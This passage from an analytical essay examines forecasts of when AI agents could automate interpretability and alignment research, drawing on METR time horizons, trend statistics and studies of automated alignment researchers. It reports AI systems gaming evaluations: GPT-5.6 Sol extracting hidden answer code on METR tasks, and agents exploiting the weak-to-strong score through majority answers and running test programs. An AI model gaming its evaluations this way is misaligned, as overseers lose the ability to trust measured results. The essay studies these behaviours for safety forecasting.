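Pfau's date therefore depends on the assumption that ability in interpretability research grows about as fast as ability on METR's tasks, and not on any interpretability results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives some support for this assumption, since it reports similar exponential trends in other domains. But the lengths of the horizons differed between domains, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If interpretability follows this pattern, a forecaster has better grounds for using METR's doubling time than for using its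 current time horizon.

A forecaster who knew the present level and the doubling time exactly could still be unsure of the date by a year or more, because the threshold is uncertain. Raising the threshold from 40 hours to 1,000 adds log₂(25), or about 4.6, doublings. That delays the date by 1.3 years if each doubling takes 100 days and by 3.2 years if each takes 250.

Pfau also points out that it is unclear how to convert researchers' working time into a time horizon. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours, but people could do much of it in parallel, and the longest part that must be done in sequence takes 125 hours. If only that part counts, the threshold falls by three doublings, which moves the date 300 to 750 days earlier.

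He doesn't apply the date to the rest of alignment research. He thinks it would take a further argument to justify assuming the same schedule for work that can't be checked automatically. He also co-wrote a more sceptical paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026), which argues that automated research could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading" safety assessments even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it.

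### The same forecast with later measurements

We can recompute the range from newer starting levels. In March 2025 the best model on METR's tasks was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of about one hour. By February 2026 it was Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon, inferred from METR's figures, was about 1 hour 10 minutes. Pfau doesn't give a success rate for his threshold, so either of Opus 4.6's horizons could be the right starting point.

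OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a third starting point. It reports how often agents complete research tasks inside the company without help. In October 2026 the estimated rate was 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to those two figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over 2 hours.

| Starting level | Earliest: 40 hours, doubling every 100 days | Middle: 200 hours, every 158 days | Latest: 1,000 hours, every 250 days |
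|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, March 2025 (METR, 50%) | September 2026 | July 2028 | January 2032 |
| 12 hours, February 2026 (METR, 50%) | August 2026 | November 2027 | July 2030 |
| 1 hour 10 minutes, February 2026 (METR, 80%) | July 2027 | May 2029 | October 2032 |
| About 2.2 hours, October 2026 (OpenAI's tasks, 50%) | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 | Late 2032 |

The middle column uses the geometric means of Pfau's ranges. His own interval of 2027 to 2030 is narrower than the first row's because the extreme values of both inputs are unlikely to occur together. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about 3.4 doublings, which makes the middle date a year and a half later.

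The earliest date in each of the first two rows has already passed. In November 2026 OpenAI still described humans as "a core part of the AI research loop", and the interpretability agents of that year were explaining components of circuits that people had chosen. So at least one assumption behind those two dates was wrong. The threshold may be higher than 40 hours, growth may have been slower than one doubling every 100 days, or METR's horizons may overstate what models can do in interpretability.

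Slow growth is the least likely of these, at least up to February 2026. Going from 1 hour to 12 hours in roughly a year takes 3.6 doublings, or one about every 100 days, which is at the fast end of Pfau's range. The threshold and the assumed match between METR's tasks and interpretability are more likely to be wrong.

This doesn't refute the forecast, since the 66% interval only begins in 2027. But a forecaster has to discard the combinations that put the date in the past, which moves the forecast later. If 10% of the original probability lay before December 2026, the new median is the original 55th percentile. The forecaster should also say now which thresholds remain possible, because a forecast can't be tested if its threshold is raised each time a date passes.

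### How well METR knows the present level

METR's dataset is far larger than anything in automated interpretability. The current version, released in January (METR, 2026), has 228 tasks, up from 170. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

METR has few tasks at the lengths that matter most. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks fell in the range from one to four hours, which decided the results of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours and on none of those of two to four hours, and METR's curve put its horizon at 59 minutes. By 2026 the shortage was among longer tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and that METR considers measurements above that length unreliable.

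With so little data on long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. In March 2026 METR tested the effect of its modelling choices. In one test, it changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The results were now strictly better, but the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

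The same review reports that METR's earlier fitting procedure mistakenly penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and using other reasonable types of curve lowered them by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks METR had published lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few machine-learning tasks on which it did unusually well.

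The task lengths also contain error. METR estimates that 80% of its researchers' guesses are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates in a noisy set are likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's tentative correction would lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR warns readers not to rely on the exact figures.

Cheating caused a different problem in June, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.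 METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

The formula converts these errors into time. The last column below uses METR's doubling time since 2023, which is about 131 days.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon | Doublings | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake corrected in March 2026 | Down by up to 20% | 0.3 | 42 days |
| Other types of success curve | Down by up to 35% | 0.6 | 81 days |
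| Leaving out published tasks, Opus 4.6 | Down by 40% | 0.7 | 97 days |
| 95% interval for Opus 4.6 | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 | 476 days |
| Treatment of cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 to over 270 hours | Over 4.6 | Over 600 days |

The mistake in the code mattered least. METR thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty in its results. Its confidence intervals allow for that uncertainty, but not for the possibility that its tasks are the wrong kind for predicting when research will be automated.

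Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they are. Using data from OpenAI and Google, he concludes that METR's trend greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI systems can complete, and that the gap is growing. A constant gap would delay the date by a fixed amount, *D* × log₂(*b*). A growing gap also lengthens the doubling time. If the overstatement *b* itself doubles every *G* days, the horizon on real research doubles every *D′* days, where

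1 ÷ D′ = 1 ÷ D − 1 ÷ G

With *D* at 131 days and *G* at a year, *D′* is about 204 days. OpenAI's figures cover too short a period to estimate *G* with any confidence. They show that the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March 2026 and had doubled by October.

METR has since changed its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new evaluations of public models. These evaluations include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

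### Three doubling times from one dataset

METR's January release gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts: 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Reaching a threshold of 1,000 hours from 12 hours in February 2026 would take 6.4 doublings. At those three rates, that would happen in July 2029, June 2028 and September 2027, respectively.

The 95% interval for the trend since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, and both of the other estimates lie outside it. The interval accounts for variation in the sample of tasks but not in the starting year. A forecaster who reports only the interval leaves out the effect of choosing a different starting year, which is larger than the effect of sampling different tasks.

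Changing the tasks also changed the trend. The doubling time for the period since 2023 was 165 days on METR's earlier suite and 131 days on the new one. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The two estimates also used somewhat different sets of models.

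Short windows give unstable estimates. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) estimated doubling times of about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. METR's later figures for similar periods are lower because the tasks and the newest models had changed.

Some doublings may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. It found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

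Part of the growth between GPT-4, at under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour, may therefore come from crossing an easy stretch of the scale. That stretch can't explain the growth from 1 hour to 12 over the following year, which all happened beyond it. One of METR's lead authors wrote in January 2026 that many people overstate the precision of METR's measurements, and the same caution applies to doubling times calculated from them.

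### A line through five points

Suppose interpretability researchers did agree on a common test and ran it on successive models. The following invented example shows how precise a forecast from a short series of results could be.

There are five measurements, evenly spaced over three years. We plot the logarithm to base 2 of each score, so that one unit is one doubling, and fit a straight line. The points scatter around the line with a standard deviation *s* of one doubling. We then extend the line for three more years. The 95% prediction interval for a new measurement at time *x* is

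fitted value ± k × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² ÷ S)

Here *n* is the number of measurements, *x̄* is their average time, and *S* is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The multiplier *k* accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the scatter from so few points. It is 3.18 for five points and would be 1.96 for a large sample.

The measurements are at 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3 years, so *x̄* is 1.5 and *S* is 5.625. At year 6, (6 − 1.5)² ÷ 5.625 is 3.6. The interval is therefore

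± 3.18 × 1 × √(1 + 0.2 + 3.6) ≈ ± 7 doublings

If the fitted line rises by one doubling a year, the central prediction for year 6 is three doublings above the line's value at year 3. The interval extends seven doublings, a factor of 128, on either side of that prediction. It therefore runs from four doublings below the year 3 value to ten above it, or from a sixteenth of that value to about a thousand times it.

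The 3.6 under the square root comes from uncertainty about the slope and grows with the square of the distance. If more precise measurements reduced the scatter to a quarter of a doubling, the interval would shrink to about ±1.7 doublings. But the calculation assumes that the straight line is correct and that the errors are independent, and a forecaster with five points can do little to check either assumption.

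### When the line reaches the threshold

A forecaster usually wants to know when a level will be reached, and that takes a different calculation. The crossing date is the distance still to go divided by the slope, and both are uncertain. Fieller's theorem gives an interval for such a ratio. It keeps every date at which the threshold lies inside the uncertainty band around the fitted line:

|fitted value at x − T| ≤ k × s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)² ÷ S)

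We dropped the 1 under the square root because it accounts for the scatter of a single new measurement, and we now want only the date at which the underlying trend crosses the threshold.

The fitted line rises by its slope each year. Far into the future, the band widens on each side by about *k* × *s* ÷ √*S* a year, which in the example is 3.18 ÷ 2.37, or 1.34 doublings. If the slope is only one doubling a year, the band widens faster than the line rises, so its lower edge eventually falls and never reaches the threshold. There is then no latest date, because the data are compatible with no growth.

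The results below all put the threshold where the fitted line reaches it three years after the last measurement.

| Measurements | Scatter | Slope | 95% interval, in years after the last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 doubling | 1 doubling a year | From 0.25, with no upper limit |
| 5 | 1 doubling | 2 doublings a year | 1.1 to 12.3 |
| 5 | 0.25 doublings | 1 doubling a year | 1.8 to 5.3 |
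| 7 | 1 doubling | 1 doubling a year | From 0.7, to more than 150 |

In the first row, the formula also allows dates more than 11 years before the first measurement. These correspond to a falling line that passed the threshold on its way down, and a forecaster can ignore them. The remaining forecast has an earliest date but no latest one, which is still somewhat useful to a planner who wants to know whether automation could happen soon.

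Two more measurements in the same three years are just enough to put an upper limit on the date, but that limit is far too distant to be useful. Reducing the scatter helps much more, which is a reason to rerun one good test on many models instead of inventing new tests. Automated interpretability doesn't yet have the five comparable points assumed in the example.

### Curves that fit equally well

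The calculation so far assumes exponential growth, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. An S-shaped curve starts out almost exponential, then levels off at a ceiling. In a faster-than-exponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings can take a finite time.

In another invented example, the horizon starts at 1 hour and doubles every six months for three years. We can compare this steady doubling with an S-shaped curve that has a ceiling of 256 hours and a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

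| Curve | Horizon at 1.5 years | Horizon at 3 years | Reaches 512 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 8 hours | 64 hours | Year 4.5 |
| S-shaped, ceiling of 256 hours | 7.8 hours | 51 hours | Never |
| Each doubling 10% quicker | 5.8 hours | 64 hours | Year 3.9 |

During the first three years, the other two curves stay within about half a doubling of the exponential one. The three would be hard to tell apart using measurements with that much scatter or more. After year 3 they separate quickly. The exponential curve reaches 4,096 hours at year 6, while the accelerating curve reaches it at year 4.6 and becomes infinite at year 6.4.

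METR uses an exponential because, for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, it fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which is one kind of faster-than-exponential curve. METR rejects the S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that when an S-shaped curve is fitted to early data, small changes in the data can give wildly different ceilings. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it doesn't rule one out within the range a forecaster cares about.

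*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, used a faster-than-exponential curve. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different measure, which compares a model's reliability with that of people on tasks of the same length, and argues that this measure fits such a curve better. It concedes that METR's own measure does not yet provide strong evidence for such a curve.

Some evidence suggests that the slope has changed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration in three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It found none in a fourth, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

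The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes a METR investigation, which found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If better models speed up the development of their successors, there is a causal reason to expect the rate of improvement to keep rising. But Anthropic's chief executive has called for laboratories to slow development, and if they do, the rate could fall for a reason that earlier measurements don't reflect.

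The scale also affects which curve a forecaster is inclined to extend, because it determines which one is a straight line and so looks simplest. Changing the scale wouldn't move the date at which a given curve crosses a given threshold. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so we can't settle whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall".

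### The case for extrapolating anyway

Defenders of extrapolation can reply that every forecast has these problems, including those based on expert judgement, and that simple trends have often done better in AI. METR published its trend in March 2025 and found that the new models it measured over the rest of the year improved at a rate consistent with that trend. This was a real test because METR had fixed its method before those models existed.

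Results from the same year counted against arguments for a sudden jump. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. When GPT-5 came out that month, METR measured its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and a commenter noted that *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve showed an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 was still well short of that in February 2026.

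Experts have also been too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, but she chose a higher median because growth seemed to be speeding up. By early March, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

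Cotra's forecast was an adjusted trend, so it isn't straightforward evidence that a trend can beat an expert. Even a forecaster who made no adjustment would have had to choose a starting year for the trend. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in late November 2025, METR's three doubling times give horizons of about 22, 45 and 124 hours for the end of 2026, and choosing among them requires expert judgement.

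The successes also come from extending a long series by about a year, on the same tasks. They give us good reason to use METR's trend to predict METR's next results, and some reason to borrow its doubling time, as Pfau did. But his forecast extends the trend by two to five years and applies it to a different kind of work, with a threshold that nobody has measured. The defence is weaker for interpretability results themselves, because we don't yet have a series whose earlier extrapolations we could check.

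## Does the record favour tasks that are easy to automate?

Even a long series of comparable results would give a misleading date if the tasks tested were easier to automate than the rest of the research. To test an AI system, a researcher needs a precisely stated task, experiments that are practical to repeat, and a way to tell whether the answer is right. These same properties make the system more likely to succeed, because it can try many approaches and keep those that score well. Task selection, the tendency to study and report tasks that are easy to specify, run and score, therefore tilts the record towards tasks that are easier to automate.

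Most of the interpretability record favours tasks that are easy to automate. OpenAI scored its neuron labels against activations it could compute. Haklay and colleagues used circuits that people had already explained, Khan and colleagues used networks built from known programs, and the auditing agents looked for a goal that researchers had planted. A researcher studying a new model has no known answer to check against, and has to decide which parts need explaining and when an explanation is good enough.

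Tests of AI research in general are similar. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list 15 selected evaluations and demonstrations. A program or a language model scores the result in 12 of them, and the other three rely on human reviewers. Naam thinks mechanical scoring biases benchmarks towards tasks that are more clear-cut than real work.

Selection can distort both the measured level of performance and its trend. Suppose tasks with a clear score make up 40% of a field, and an agent succeeds at 80% of them and 10% of the rest. A record of only the scorable tasks would show a success rate of 80%, but the agent's rate across the whole field would be 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10%, or 38%.

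A change in the mix of tasks can distort the trend. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled between March and October 2026, but warned that part of the gain might come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. OpenAI gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers had delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring had grown from 20% of the total in March to 60% in October, the average success rate would have risen from 36% to 57% without the agents improving at either.

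Nothing suggests that the mix of tasks changed that much, and it may have changed in the other direction. OpenAI found that its researchers gave agents longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, which would make the success rates understate the agents' progress.

### Which parts of alignment research have a score?

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides alignment work into empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work, and we can use this division to see what the record leaves out. Empirical research is designing and running experiments once someone has decided what to aim for. Conceptual research is working out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct alignment work is making a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data.

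In the case of sycophancy, finding out which training method reduces a model's score on a benchmark is empirical research. Deciding what separates sycophancy from politeness, and whether the benchmark separates them correctly, is conceptual research. Removing flattering replies from the training data of a model due for release is direct work.

Cotton-Barratt counts designing benchmarks and other measures as conceptual research, although empirical researchers do much of it and often find it the hardest part of their job. He expects the rest of empirical research to suit AI systems well, because it needs nearly the same skills as research on making AI more capable. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no verifiable signal of progress. By this division, agents that raise the score on a benchmark people chose have automated empirical research without the part that researchers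 often find hardest.

Joe Carlsmith's argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research* depends on whether people can evaluate the work. Another team can rerun a training experiment or an intervention on a network. But if an agent proposes a new account of what honesty requires of an AI system, there may be nothing to rerun, and reviewers have to use their own judgement or trust the agent. Bowkis and colleagues argue that research of this kind will contain systematic errors that nobody notices. The errors will also be correlated because the agents share weights and training data, so ten agents that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

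Researchers have good reasons to select gradable tasks. Chen and colleagues, who had agents train models to behave better, chose their problem partly because a benchmark can measure whether a fix works, which makes the problem safer to automate than research that depends on fallible human judgement. This selection misleads forecasters only if they treat the results as representative of all alignment research.

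### Agents that can see their score

Anthropic published two studies in 2026 in which agents worked on an alignment problem with a fixed measure of success. The first, from April, was on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues call this task outcome-gradable, meaning that a fixed measure can score the result without expert judgement, and note that most alignment research is not outcome-gradable.

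The teacher was a model with half a billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. The teacher labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and the student has to learn more from them than the teacher knows. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

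Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents had more time and more freedom than the people. If the two authors worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' 800. They were also tuning published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The result shows that agents can greatly improve on a week's tuning of older methods, but not how they would compare with people who had 800 hours to invent something.

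People also did some of the research before the agents began. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the team deliberately chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation". The researchers gave each agent a different, vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human PGR.

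Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and code, retuning only their settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics. On code its PGR was 0.47, still double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

In the last test, the researchers used one of the methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems. The 0.5-point improvement was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have been tested in production. The researchers suspect that they were at fault, since they tried only one simple way of extracting the model's own preferences.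 This single trial is weak evidence that such methods fail at scale, but it was the study's only test on the kind of model that companies release.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks and disqualified the results. They used chat preferences for the main search because that dataset was harder to exploit. Even with a score that looks objective, people had to notice when it stopped measuring what they cared about.

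### Ten failures with benchmarks

The August study by Chen and colleagues was broader, covering ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result and trained the model for about half an hour. It then received a score on three to five public benchmarks and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

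On each benchmark, the score was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises a method for doing badly on any one benchmark. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. A method that makes no progress on one gap scores zero overall.

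Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For each failure, the researchers also tested the top method on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and it beat the untrained model on all ten. The methods kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also did better in almost every comparison under Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke misbehaviour in another.

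This is much stronger evidence that the agents' methods transfer than the weak-to-strong study provided. The breadth of the scoring seems to have mattered, because agents that optimised a single benchmark found nothing that generalised. But the methods transferred only to new tests of the same ten failures. If nobody has characterised a failure, there is no benchmark for an agent to optimise. Chen and colleagues warn that some dangerous failures may be like this, because they were too rare or minor in earlier models for anyone to build a test.

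The researchers also selected which models the agents worked on. They kept a pairing of failure and model only if the model originally scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every benchmark, and then preferred the model with the most room to improve. This is sensible for measuring improvement, and the floor of 0.05 excluded cases in which the model might simply lack the ability to behave well. But because of this selection, the figures of 26% to 96% don't estimate how much of a failure agents would fix in a model picked at random.

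The tests may also have missed some harmful side effects. The trained models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by around 10 points in several. None was disqualified for this, because the samples were too small to establish a fall smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. The team then implemented the proposals, and the best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the average human proposal. It reports a much smaller advantage, 20%, over the best human proposal.

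The people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. To isolate the value of human judgement, they also ran 30 searches that started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This suggests that human direction adds little when an agent can try hundreds of ideas and see which score best, but it doesn't show how much direction helps when there is no score.

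The study also includes a test on a production model. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and over 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is more encouraging than the April test on Sonnet 4. However, the agent optimised a Petri score and the final result was also measured with Petri, so the test doesn't show how the model would do on other measures.

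The study's original title included the claim that automated researchers can "reliably mitigate" alignment failures. The current title is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), and the abstract now describes the human proposals as "one-shot" methods. The abstract gives no reason for either change. The new title fits the experiments better because people had characterised every failure before the agents started.

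### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested what happens when an AI agent has no measure to optimise. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not made public, so the agent couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. They gave the agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, one of the questions, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power, and asked it to write a publishable paper. The original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

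The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, rating them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, had a similar result.

The agents proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, so they didn't lack ideas. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as findings. They also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems that the authors later raised and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

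Chen and colleagues also used Opus 4.8. In their study it beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks, while in the other study it produced no acceptable paper in two attempts. The comparison isn't controlled, because the agents worked in different software and a publishable paper is a higher bar than an improved score. But both studies used the same model, so the difference in results must come from the tasks, the standards or the set-up. To a forecaster who had only Chen and colleagues' results, the model would look close to replacing researchers.

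Two papers are a very small sample. An agent with a 78% chance of writing an acceptable paper would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time, so the rejections alone can't rule out a high success rate. The low ratings and detailed reviews are more informative than the number of rejections. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they might have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but think the papers were too poor for either to have changed the verdicts.

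In one respect the test was easier than real research, because the agents received a question that experts already thought was worth months of work. Africa's argument about vague concerns and precise questions, discussed earlier, suggests that people had already done the hardest part of the research.

### Real tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's internal data cover far more tasks, chosen by researchers who wanted the work done. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam used the company's September figures to estimate that, from January to July 2026, its models had an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes on research tasks done without human help. The models succeeded unaided on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam's November update put the horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes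 for Google.

Naam compares the September figure with an 80% horizon of about four hours on METR's tasks, which is 16 times as long. The four-hour figure is extrapolated from GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a general capability index. METR's own estimate of the 80% horizon for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, was three hours, which is 12 times the September figure.

Part of this gap may come from how the two sources measure human time. METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers are specialists in their own projects. If they are ten times faster, a task that METR records as four hours would take them 24 minutes, which is much closer to the models' 15 minutes. In his November update, Naam puts the gap at 33 times, so the same adjustment would still leave a factor of about three.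 The data support the view that benchmark tasks are easier than real ones, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how much faster specialists are, which nobody has measured well.

OpenAI's data are also subject to selection. An AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Vague or exploratory work is probably the most likely to be left out. Researchers may also keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to fail. Both kinds of selection would make the agents look better at research as a whole than they are. OpenAI also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

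A clear score doesn't necessarily make a task easy for agents. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The agents did worse at building than at communicating, even though code is usually easier to check than a written summary. This may be partly because failures in code are easier to detect, and partly because the code belongs to large and unusual systems. Whatever the reason, a forecaster can't tell which parts of research can be automated just by asking whether they have a score.

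### What automating part of the work achieves

Suppose that agents take over the gradable part of alignment research and people keep the rest. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, a project that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − *p* for the unchanged part and *p* ÷ *s* for the accelerated part. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

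Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In a 12-month project, six months might go to running experiments and six to choosing the question, designing the measure and interpreting the results. If agents make the experiments ten times as fast, the experiments take about 18 days and the project takes 6.6 months. Even if the experiments took no time, the project would still take six months, so fully automating half of the work only doubles the pace.

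| Share automated | Automated part 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Beyond a certain point, making the agents faster hardly helps, and progress depends on how much of the work they can do. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and to become the main bottlenecks.

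Checking the agents' work adds to what people still have to do. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which presents three case studies from the organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that each run produces a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled code changes, and that researchers who read through them often form wrong impressions. If reviewing the agents' experiments takes people an extra tenth of the original project time, the best possible speed-up in the half-automated project falls from 2 to 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.

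The same formula can be used to estimate how much work AI has taken over from an observed speed-up. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's capability scores. AI alone would then have produced a speed-up of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.72. If scores rise in proportion to the pace of research, AI must have taken over at least 1 − 1 ÷ 1.72, or 42%, of the work that limits progress. This is a rough estimate for capabilities research, where good measures are plentiful. The share for alignment research could be much lower.

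The formula's main weakness is that it treats the two parts of the work as separate. Anthropic suggests that running many experiments might replace some of the judgement that people now supply, since an agent that can try every direction has less need to guess which is best. The August finding that human ideas didn't improve the agents' results supports this. If so, *p* is larger than researchers' current use of time suggests. But the search still requires telling good results from bad ones, and the agents of Kirgis and colleagues did that badly.

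### Can automated research build the missing measures?

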